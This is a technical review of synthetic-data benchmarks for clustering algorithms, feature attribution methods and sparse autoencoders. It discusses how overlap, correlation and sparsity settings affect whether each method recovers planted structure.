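A factorial design tests every combination of settings, so it can show whether the effect of one setting depends on the others, which varying one at a time cannot. Ryosuke Motegi and Yoichi Seki used this design in *A simulation study of cluster search algorithms* to compare six algorithms that determine the number of clusters automatically. They crossed 2, 6 and 18 dimensions with average MixSim overlaps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with 3, 6 and 12 equally common clusters. They also varied the covariance, using four types, and the sample size, using 3,000 and 9,000 points, plus 27,000 in 18 dimensions. This gave 252 scenarios, or 216 for Dip-means, which was too slow for the largest samples.

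They generated 100 datasets for each scenario. They ran each algorithm ten times per dataset and kept the run with the best fit, except for G-means, which they ran once because it involves no randomness. They then averaged the ARI over the datasets. The table gives medians over scenarios. The last column is the error in the number of clusters, (K̂ − K)/(K − 1), which is −1 if the algorithm always reports one cluster.

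| Algorithm | What it fits | Median ARI | Median error in number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML-EM | Gaussian mixture | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| PG-means | Gaussian mixture | 0.55 | −0.39 |
| G-means | Cluster centres | 0.52 | +0.54 |
| SMLSOM | Gaussian mixture | 0.50 | −0.37 |
| X-means | Cluster centres | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Dip-means | Cluster centres | 0.31 | −0.56 |

X-means has a median error near zero in the number of clusters only because it overestimated in some scenarios and underestimated in others. PG-means may look better than it should because the averages leave out datasets on which it failed in all ten runs, which occurred in 26 scenarios.

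Clustering became harder with more dimensions, more overlap and more clusters. Motegi and Seki looked for interactions by fitting a regression with a penalty that removes weak terms, and 12 of 31 candidates remained. Larger samples helped the mixture-fitting algorithms, especially in 18 dimensions, but not X-means or G-means. A mixture of 12 Gaussians in 18 dimensions with unrestricted covariances has 2,279 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 3,000 points.

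More data could make G-means split clusters too many times. G-means splits a cluster if its points do not look Gaussian along one direction. An imperfect earlier split can leave a cluster with a few points from its neighbour, and a larger sample makes the small distortion easier to detect, so G-means splits again. Dip-means looks for two peaks in the distances from one point to the others. At a fixed overlap, extra dimensions merge the peaks. With six dimensions, an overlap of 0.05 and identical round clusters, 53% of Dip-means runs found only one cluster.

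According to the abstract, overlap affects the mixture-fitting algorithms less than the centre-based ones, but none of the 12 remaining terms was an interaction between algorithm and overlap. The study also had no oracle. Since it fixed the average overlap, the Bayes error could rise with the number of clusters, so some of the decline may reflect lost information.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a tester wants to know how overlap and dimension affect an attribution method meant to recover a classifier's weights. The mixture has two equally common components with identity covariance and means at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. The true weights point along the difference between the means, and the recovery score is the cosine between the attribution and that direction.

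1. Cross Δ = 4, 2 and 1 with d = 10, 100 and 1,000 features, using 1,000 training points. Add a null cell with Δ = 0 for each d.
2. In each cell, generate 30 independent datasets, each with a new random direction for the difference between the means.
3. For each dataset, train three networks from different random seeds and explain their predictions on 1,000 new points. Average over points and networks to get one score per dataset.
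4. Run the oracle, which subtracts one component's average from the other's, on the same training sample. Score random directions as well.
5. Subtract the method's score from the oracle's in each dataset, and compute the mean gap and its 95% interval from the 30 differences.
6. Repeat the grid with 10 training points per feature.

Because the direction is random, no procedure that sees only the training sample can outscore this oracle on average. The formula given earlier, Δ/√(Δ² + 4d/n), predicts the oracle's score in each cell.

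| Δ | Bayes error | Oracle, d = 10 | Oracle, d = 100 | Oracle, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.981 | 0.845 | 0.447 |

In the repeat grid, d/n is always 0.1, so the oracle's score stays close to the values for d = 100 in every column. If the method's score still falls as d increases, a shortage of data per feature is not the reason.

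Each dataset must count as one observation in the confidence intervals, because all explanations within a dataset depend on the same training sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between datasets and 0.2 between points within a dataset, treating all 30,000 points as independent gives an interval of ±0.002 instead of the correct ±0.019. Training with more seeds makes each dataset's score more precise but does not increase the number of observations.

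Reruns also show how large a difference in scores could be due to noise. Chanin calculates that if the tester estimates the standard deviation from five reruns, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations to be distinguishable at the 95% level. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a difference of 0.03 between two methods is too small.

In this mixture, the difference between the means is both the oracle and a baseline that ignores the model, so a high score cannot show that an attribution method describes the network. The tester should repeat some cells with correlated features, where the optimal weights point in a different direction from the difference between the means.

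### Reading a falling curve

The next table gives invented scores for two methods in the cells with 1,000 features.

| Δ | Oracle | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Both methods score much lower as overlap increases. Method A stays within 0.03 of the oracle, so almost all of its decline comes from lost information. Method B's gap from the oracle grows from 0.02 to 0.25, so its explanations missed information about the true weights that was still in the sample.

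The network may be responsible for that gap. To check, the tester can score the network's gradient, averaged over the test points, against the true weights. Suppose the gradient scores 0.57 at Δ = 2. Method B's total shortfall of 0.45 then has three parts: 0.29 from the limited sample, 0.14 from training and 0.02 from the explanation method. The last part can be negative if the method's errors move its answer towards the truth, so the tester should also compare the explanation directly with the network's gradient.

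If the oracle scores no better than random directions, the cell contains too little information to compare methods, and the tester should leave it out of any ranking.

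## What the tests have found about feature attribution

Attribution methods tend to score worse when features are correlated, and their ranking depends on the model and the scoring formula. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024, and some comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026. The effect of overlap is much less clear, because the benchmarks rarely vary overlap separately from other factors.

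### Correlated features in XAI-Bench

Liu and colleagues' 2021 experiments with XAI-Bench used five features drawn from a Gaussian, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. They trained each model on 1,000 points and explained its predictions on 100 others. The main experiments do not use XAI-Bench's mixtures, so they have no component overlap to vary.

The table shows their results at ρ = 0.5 for a neural network trained to predict a sum of nonlinear functions of four features. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on each other. MAPLE fits a local model to nearby training points, and breakDown greedily picks the features with the greatest effect on the output.

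| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.019 |
| L2X | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | −0.014 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | −0.127 | 0.126 |
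| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.114 |

Faithfulness replaces one feature at a time, using its distribution given the other features, and correlates the changes in output with the method's scores. Monotonicity checks whether features with higher scores change the output more as they are added one by one. ROAR checks something similar after retraining the model without the top-ranked features. Infidelity compares the change in output after a noisy perturbation with the change the scores predict.

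All five measures compare the explanation with the trained model, not with the planted function. The exact Shapley values here are conditional, which is the kind SHAPR is designed to estimate. SHAP's shortcut assumes independent features, so the two methods compute different quantities, which partly explains the gap between 0.93 and 0.81.

breakDown had the worst correlation with the Shapley values but the best monotonicity. That win means little, because every method's monotonicity was between 0.517 and 0.562 and random scores reached 0.525. L2X came second on infidelity although its faithfulness was zero. Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and Liu and colleagues scaled L2X's scores to sum to 1, which may have helped it. They also trained L2X on only 1,000 points, while its developers had used a million.

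Faithfulness generally fell as ρ rose. With a linear target and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9, but LIME lost up to about 90% of its faithfulness at ρ = 0.99. Part of such a fall can come from the measure itself, because even a perfectly computed SHAP score can lose faithfulness. For a linear model, SHAP's shortcut scores feature i as wᵢ times the feature's distance from its mean. The faithfulness measure compares that score with wᵢ times the part of the feature that the other four do not predict. The two are equal at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.99 the unpredicted part has a standard deviation of only 0.11 and a correlation of 0.11 with the feature.

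In Liu and colleagues' tests on a step-shaped target, MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree than on a linear regression or a neural network, while SHAP, SHAPR and LIME each performed similarly on all three models.

### Suppressors in linear images

The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, by Wilming and colleagues, scores explanations against the planted signal instead. It generates images of 8 × 8 pixels from

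x = λ₁ay + λ₂du + λ₃η

where y is the class, +1 or −1, and a is the signal pattern. The pattern d is a distractor whose strength u is random and unrelated to the class, and η is correlated Gaussian noise. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. A correct explanation, by the association criterion, highlights only the left side.

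This is a mixture of two Gaussians with equal covariances. The weights λ sum to 1, and λ₂ always equals λ₃, so raising λ₁ strengthens the signal and weakens the noise. Raising λ₁ also reduces the overlap, because Δ is proportional to λ₁/(1 − λ₁). Δ grows by a factor of 2.1 between λ₁ = 0.04 and λ₁ = 0.08. If the Bayes error were 1% at 0.08, it would be 13% at 0.04.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five values of λ₁ from 0 to 0.08. At zero, every method ranked the pixels no better than chance. At 0.08 the classifiers were almost perfect, and the methods had separated into three groups:

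- The pattern method, its neural-network extensions PatternNet and PatternAttribution, and FIRM, which uses the average output given one feature, came close to a perfect AUC.
- SHAP and two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, had moderate scores.
- LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6. Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable, also did poorly.

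SHAP assigned importance to the suppressor even in the version that accounts for correlations, as expected from the formulas for conditional Shapley values. Permutation importance and relevance propagation scored the upper right corner higher than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

The structure of the mixture helps explain why LIME still scored poorly when the signal was stronger. Changing λ₁ rescales the covariance matrix and the difference between the means, but it does not change the direction of the optimal weights. A stronger signal therefore lets a classifier estimate those weights more accurately without reducing the best classifier's relative reliance on the suppressor. The pattern method instead estimates the difference between the means, which is the answer key in this test, so its score approaches 1 as the estimate improves.

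In a second experiment, the signal appeared only in the upper left, where the distractor covered it completely. Precision at 90% specificity is the share of highlighted pixels that contain signal when the threshold rejects 90% of pixels without signal. It dropped sharply for methods that credit suppressors, while AUC fell less. Some of the drop may come from the smaller target of only 8 signal pixels. At this specificity, a method that finds half the signal pixels has a precision of 63% if there are 16 of them but 42% if there are 8.

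All images in this benchmark share one correct explanation. PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave the best explanations of single images, but these closely matched the average over all images and hardly resembled the image being explained. The test therefore cannot show whether the two methods would follow a signal whose position changed from image to image.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain a T or an L built from four square blocks. For three of the four problems, the generator scales the shapes and the backgrounds to the same overall strength and then computes

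x = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

so α sets the share of signal. In the fourth, multiplicative problem, the shape changes the contrast of the background. The background is white noise (independent in every pixel), smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels around a shape can act as suppressors.

The table gives the values of α and the accuracy of a fully connected network. Clark and colleagues chose α separately for each problem and background so that average accuracy was at least 80%.

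| Problem | What separates the classes | α, white noise | α, smoothed noise | Accuracy, white noise | Accuracy, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left or L at bottom right | 0.03 | 0.02 | 87.9% | 100% |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, as changes in contrast | 0.64 | 0.04 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| XOR | T and L have the same sign or opposite signs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.9% | 100% |
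| Rigid | T or L at a random position and rotation | 0.575 | 0.375 | 88.9% | 99.5% |

They generated 40,000 images for each combination and tested 16 attribution methods. They used two main scores. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on the planted shapes. The other score is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the shapes. For comparison, they also scored four maps that ignore the model: random values, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors.

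No method was best in every setting. Scores were lower on smoothed noise than on white noise in most settings, and mass accuracy dropped most clearly in the rigid problem. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR problems. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the shapes stayed in place but badly when they moved, which fits the doubt about them from the linear images.

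Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores on smoothed noise to suppressors. In three of the four problems, α changed along with the noise, which could also have affected the scores. However, greater overlap between the classes cannot explain the lower scores in the linear problem. With white noise and α = 0.03, each shape has length 1 after scaling and the noise in each of the 4,096 pixels has a standard deviation of 1/64, so Δ ≈ 64√2 × 0.03/0.97 = 2.8. The best possible accuracy is then about 92%, and the trained models reached 88% to 90%. With smoothed noise they reached almost 100% despite the weaker signal, so the classes must overlap less, probably because a model can use the pixels around a shape to cancel slowly varying noise.

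The answer key for the XOR problem doesn't match the association criterion, although Clark and colleagues state that it does. As in the earlier four-component example, the classes differ only in how features combine, so no single pixel is associated with the label.

Mass accuracy also needs a different baseline for each problem, because a uniform map's score equals the share of the image that the planted shapes cover. That share is 12.5% in the linear problem and 1.6% in the rigid one, before smoothing enlarges the shapes.

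### Different models, different explanations

Clark and colleagues found that explanations of a convolutional network were better than those of a fully connected network in the rigid problem, but often worse when the shapes stayed in place. In the rigid problem with smoothed noise, the two networks had accuracies of 100% and 99.5%, so a user could not have predicted the difference in explanation quality from accuracy.

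On white noise, the fully connected network misclassified 11% of the rigid images. These errors were a failure to learn, since at α = 0.575 even the most similar T and L images are tens of standard deviations apart. The blame problem described earlier therefore applies to the network's explanation scores.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* describes a design that tests each method first on the true function, then on a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network trained on noisy samples of that function. Any additional error on the trained models includes the models' own mistakes, such as interactions they learned that the function does not contain.

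### Edges and brightness

The success of the Laplace filter suggests that some attribution methods respond to visible structure whether or not the model uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a direct test of this, using translucent watermarks on images from two classes. In one version the watermark depended on the class, in another it appeared regardless of class, and in a third there was none. The attribution methods behaved much like edge detectors. They also gave watermarks substantially less importance when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels. The paper concludes that visual prominence affected the scores more than the models' learned associations did.

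Some sensitivity to the encoding follows from the formulas. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives a small score to a pixel encoded as a small number, unless its gradient is large.

The finding also limits what a high score on the rigid problem can show. Clark and colleagues caution that the high α in that problem made the shapes unusually prominent. A method that highlights prominent shapes would score well even if it revealed nothing about the model.

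### Correcting for suppressors

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, a local version of the pattern method. It starts with the weights w of a linear explanation such as LIME's. It then scores each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output wᵀx, giving more weight to training points near the input being explained.

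One example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 the scores are −1, 2 and 3, and the suppressor x₃ gets the largest score. Multiplying these scores by the covariance matrix of the features gives −1, 2 and 0, so x₃ no longer gets any attribution.

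Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any symmetric neighbourhood, but their derivation uses the covariance of the whole data set, which differs from that of a narrower neighbourhood. If d has variance 1 and the weights fall off as exp(−distance²/2), the scores are proportional to −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, and the suppressor outranks x₁. In a very small neighbourhood, the method returns the original gradient. The user therefore has to choose between following local changes in the model and removing suppressors.

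When researchers reran XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid problems, except on rigid shapes with smoothed noise, where the edge filters matched or beat it. They tuned each method's settings with up to 200 trials against the known answers on validation images. This makes the comparison fairer than one with default settings, but nobody could tune a method this way on real data.

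One of their experiments comes closer than the original benchmark to isolating the effect of correlation. It fixes α at 0.2 in the XOR problem and gradually replaces white noise with smoothed noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse. The overlap may still have changed, because smoothed noise hides a shape less than the same amount of white noise does. The total amount of noise may also have varied, because under the printed formula an equal blend of two independent noises with the same variance has half that variance.

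Whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, is another possible remedy. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests it on the smoothed XAI-TRIS backgrounds. In a calculation for the earlier two-feature suppressor mixture, symmetric whitening, which multiplies the data by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, reduces the second feature's optimal weight from 1.01 to 0.39 times the first's. The weight does not reach zero because each whitened feature blends both original features.

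### Rankings that depend on the score

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the ranking depended on how much of each map they scored. The table compares scores for the whole map with scores for only the regions with importance above 0.9. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Earth mover's distance, whole map | Earth mover's distance, above 0.9 | Importance outside lesions, whole map | Importance outside lesions, above 0.9 |
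|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

On whole maps, integrated gradients did best on both measures, and PatternLocal did worse than the edge filter. Above the threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but integrated gradients still placed a smaller share of importance outside the lesions. That share varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The paper concludes that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. For the brain scans, this is true only when the threshold is applied and the methods are compared by distance.

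The answer key can favour a method in the same way. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a test with 50 features in ten correlated groups of five, where the label depends on the average of each group. The test's key divides credit equally within each group, as DASH, the method the paper introduces, is designed to do. The paper acknowledges that other keys are valid, since a model may rely on only one feature from a correlated pair.

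### The missing test of overlap

None of these classification benchmarks changes the correlation while holding the Bayes error fixed. This would be easy to do in the earlier two-feature example, where both features have variance 1 and only x₁ has different means. If the features have correlation ρ within each component and the means of x₁ differ by δ, then Δ = δ/√(1 − ρ²) and the optimal weights are proportional to (1, −ρ). Raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 while reducing δ by 40% keeps Δ, and therefore the Bayes error, constant, so any change in the recovery score would have to come from the correlation.

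Wilming and colleagues instead changed the overlap and kept the correlations within each class the same. But they always trained on 800 images, so greater overlap also made the weights less accurate. Repeating the test with more training images at each λ₁ would show how much of the loss comes from estimation error in the weights.

Some newer designs have separate settings for some properties of the data, but not for overlap. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses Gaussian features with one setting for their correlation, ρ, and another for the strength of their interactions. The effects of these settings are fully separate only when ρ = 0. When features are correlated, the average of x₁x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁², so an explanation without interactions can capture part of the product. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*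 (2025) plants a short pattern in Gaussian noise and varies its length or height between classes, which also changes how easily a classifier can tell the classes apart.

Several benchmarks also leave out many of the points that overlap affects most. Clark and colleagues scored only images that every suitable model had classified correctly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark with planted noise features, keeps only the correctly classified points, about 840 to 921 of every 1,000. For two equally common components at Δ = 2, the highest responsibility is below 0.75 for about 27% of all points, but for only 20% of the points that the best classifier gets right. A method that fails mainly on ambiguous points would therefore look better than it is.

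## What the tests have found about sparse autoencoders

Tests of feature attribution start from a model that has learned to predict labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on unlabelled points and has to find the planted structure in them. In most of the tests below, the SAE is trained on the generator's points instead of a network's activations, so the tester does not have to check whether a network learned the planted mechanism.

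An SAE learns features called latents. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine where it is active, and a decoder direction. The tester chooses the number of latents and sets L0, the average number active at a point, either directly or through a penalty. In the tests, SAEs that reconstruct the points well often fail to recover the planted structure.

### Mixtures and sparse sums

Each point in a mixture comes from one component, while each point in a sparse sum combines several planted directions, x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, where most of the coefficients aᵢ are zero. Researchers who study language models usually assume a sum. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

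Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that most methods for finding low-dimensional structure assume a mixture and group the points by giving each one a label. When each point is a sum of components, it has no single label, so a method has to group learned directions rather than points.

A sum is formally a mixture with one component for every possible set of active directions. If 4 of 48 planted items are active at each point, there are 194,580 such sets. An SAE that learns a prototype for each component would need at least that many latents, while one that learns a few directions for each item could work with a few hundred at most. Choosing a mixture or a sum can therefore determine which SAE does better.

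### Gaussian clusters

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on synthetic mixtures of Gaussian clusters. They used each encoder's formula to work out the region in which a latent can be active, and predicted that an SAE would isolate a cluster only if the cluster fits such a region.

A latent in a ReLU SAE is active where wᵀx + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU adds a learned threshold, but the region is still a half-space. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents at each point and sets the rest to zero. Its latents are active in wedges that spread out from the origin, which suits clusters that lie in different directions. Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from x to a learned prototype wᵢ for each latent:

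z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax turns a list of scores into nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and sets the low ones to exactly zero.

The first experiment used two-dimensional data. A single straight line could separate any outer cluster from all the others, but not a cluster close to the origin. The table compares how well individual latents identified one cluster of each kind.

| SAE | Region where a latent is active | F1, separable cluster | F1, non-separable cluster |
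|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| TopK | Wedges from the origin | Lower, though the best latent did well | Similar to the separable cluster |
| SpaDE | Neighbourhood of a prototype | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A half-space containing the target cluster and two others of the same size would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, which gives the F1 limit of 0.5. The ReLU and JumpReLU codes did merge three clusters. TopK did worse than predicted. Its wedges should have separated some clusters that no straight line can separate.

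SpaDE succeeded in large part because the test data had almost exactly the structure it assumes. For equally common spherical components with variance σ², the responsibilities are the softmax of −‖x − μₖ‖²/2σ². If the prototypes are the component means and λ = 1/2σ², SpaDE's encoder computes the same scores and differs only in applying sparsemax instead of softmax.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The clusters had similar total variance, and each varied equally in all of its own directions. A TopK SAE activates k latents for every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster reached 80% at k = 8. The other three SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters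 at most settings. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's number of active latents nearly equalled each cluster's dimension.

A fixed k does not fully explain the TopK result. In a Gaussian cluster with 126 equal directions, the largest 40 or so coordinates of a point account for about 80% of the variance. An SAE with one latent for each end of every axis could pass the threshold at a k of about 40 if latents for other clusters did not interfere. Interference was unavoidable because subspaces of 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space share at least 60 dimensions.

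SpaDE, the best method on the mixture, uses prototypes, but Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mutually exclusive clusters. Bhalla and colleagues prove that prototypes cannot recover the separate parts of a sum. Suppose every point is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, where both circles have radius 1 and lie in planes at right angles. A prototype that sits on the data is at a distance of 1 from each circle, so it represents a combination and neither circle alone. Ten prototypes could cover one circle, but covering all combinations equally finely would take 100.

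### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues built their synthetic data as a sum of known directions that satisfies the usual assumptions about SAEs. Each direction was active independently of the others, with a coefficient near 1. They gave every SAE the same number of latents (3,200) and the same L0 (20) as the generator, and required a cosine similarity above 0.8 for a match.

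The tests compared TopK and JumpReLU with two other designs. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents in a batch, so some points can use more latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the data from the full list of latents and also from several shorter portions of it, each starting at the first latent. This pushes general features to the front of the list.

When all directions were active equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to recover nearly all the directions, so the other SAEs must have failed for some other reason.

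An explained variance of 67% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an SAE's directions are random and unrelated to the planted ones. For any given point of length 1, the 20 directions closest to it have an average cosine c of about 0.28. Adding them up with weights c gives a vector whose component along the point is Σc² ≈ 1.57. The rest is at right angles to the point and has a squared length of about 1.45, because the directions mostly cancel there. With the best overall scale factor, the share of variance explained is

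1.57² / (1.57² + 1.45) ≈ 0.63

An untrained TopK SAE could therefore explain about 63%, only slightly less than the trained SAEs that failed.

Encoding would still be difficult if the planted directions were known. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.1. When 20 directions are active, their overlaps add an error with a standard deviation of almost 0.5 to the reading for any one direction. More than 50 of the 3,180 inactive directions then have a reading above 1, the typical value for an active one. An encoder that chose latents by these readings would often choose the wrong ones, which reduces the advantage of having the right dictionary.

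Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit did not match the data especially well, because the number of active directions varied from point to point with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK could in principle have followed this variation more closely.

In a second version, some directions were active on about 6% of points and others on only 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity here, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions. An average over all directions also doesn't show which ones the SAE found.

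### Correlated and nested features

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, also builds each data point as a sum of known feature directions, but its features are related to each other. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at each point. To create correlations, the generator draws one Gaussian number per feature from a correlated distribution and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's intended frequency.

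The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal", so they could not be active together. Each set of siblings therefore resembles a small mixture inside the larger sum.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect language models to contain more features than any SAE has latents. No SAE could therefore recover all the features, so a fairer standard is how well each latent detects the feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. Logistic regressions on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, which shows that a simple linear classifier could use the information. Unlike the SAEs, these classifiers were trained with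 labels.

Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the planted features poorly. They choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution and choose the next latent to fit what remains, so later choices can correct earlier errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their recovery scores fell. Unrelated directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, so a method that picks latents one by one can fit a point more closely with the wrong latents.

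Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1. A latent that blends two features helps reconstruction more when the features often occur together.

### Too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* isolates the effect of L0. Its planted directions are all at right angles, so overlap between them cannot cause errors. In the smallest test, five features are each active 40% of the time, so an average of two are active at once (a true L0 of 2). One of the features is correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, it mixed the correlated feature into the other four latents, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, it mixed the feature in with a minus sign.

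Mixing features can reduce the error of an SAE that has too few latents. Suppose features A and B each have the value 0 or 1, A is active 40% of the time, and the SAE has no latent for B. B is active on 60% of the points with A and 30% of the others. If the SAE always adds B's average, 0.42, the mean squared error for B is 0.244. If it adds 0.3 everywhere and another 0.3 whenever A is active, the error falls to 0.222. The latent for A then points along A + 0.3B, which has a cosine of 0.96 with A. Leaving out more features adds more such terms to the latent's direction.

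The larger test has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the planted directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

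Setting L0 too low did more damage in this test than setting it too high. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, but with an L0 of 18, many were still correct. The SAE recovered the features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

A high L0 can also be very damaging if the space is small. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, with an average of 1.6 features active at a time. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. The directions it used are the columns of its weight matrix, so Bal could score SAEs against model truth. For each k, the table shows averages over three TopK SAEs with 128 latents each. A direction counts as recovered if its absolute cosine with some latent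 is at least 0.90.

| Active latents k | Reconstruction error | Directions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

Reconstruction improved by a factor of 34, but recovery of the known components fell sharply. With 13 latents active in an 8-dimensional space, many different dictionaries can reproduce a point almost exactly.

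The best L0 also depends on which score is used. Shi and colleagues report that in Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, directions matched best at one L0 and active points at another. They also describe a theoretical analysis that found recovery only within a narrow range of sparsity.

### Matched directions that are never active

A latent can point in the right direction but stay inactive when the feature is present. Bal tested this by presenting one feature at a time to the SAEs with k = 4 and k = 13, setting the activity of the latent that best matched the feature to zero, and measuring the change in the network's output. If the latent is never active, removing it changes nothing, and Bal calls it causally inert.

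In the poor SAE (k = 13), the best match was inert for 17 of the 22 features (77%). In the good SAE (k = 4), it was inert for 2 of 22 (9%). The abstract describes the 77% as features that had passed the cosine threshold of 0.90, but the detailed results show that only one of the 17 had, and most of the others were poor matches.

A repeat with stricter control of random variation gives a better estimate. Of the 18 features that the poor SAE matched above the threshold, 3 (17%) were inert. Of the good SAE's 22 matched features, 2 were again inert. But the repeat used one SAE per setting, and its "poor" SAE matched far more features than the earlier ones with k = 13, which averaged 2 or 3. These percentages are therefore not stable estimates of how often the problem occurs.

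All five inert matches in the repeat occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. For one such pair, the SAE had a latent along the shared axis that was active for one feature and never for the other. The absolute cosine ignores the sign, so the latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both, with a cosine of 0.9997 for the feature that never activated it. Forcing the latent to a negative value raised that feature in the output. A user could therefore change the feature through this latent but could not detect it from the latent's activity.

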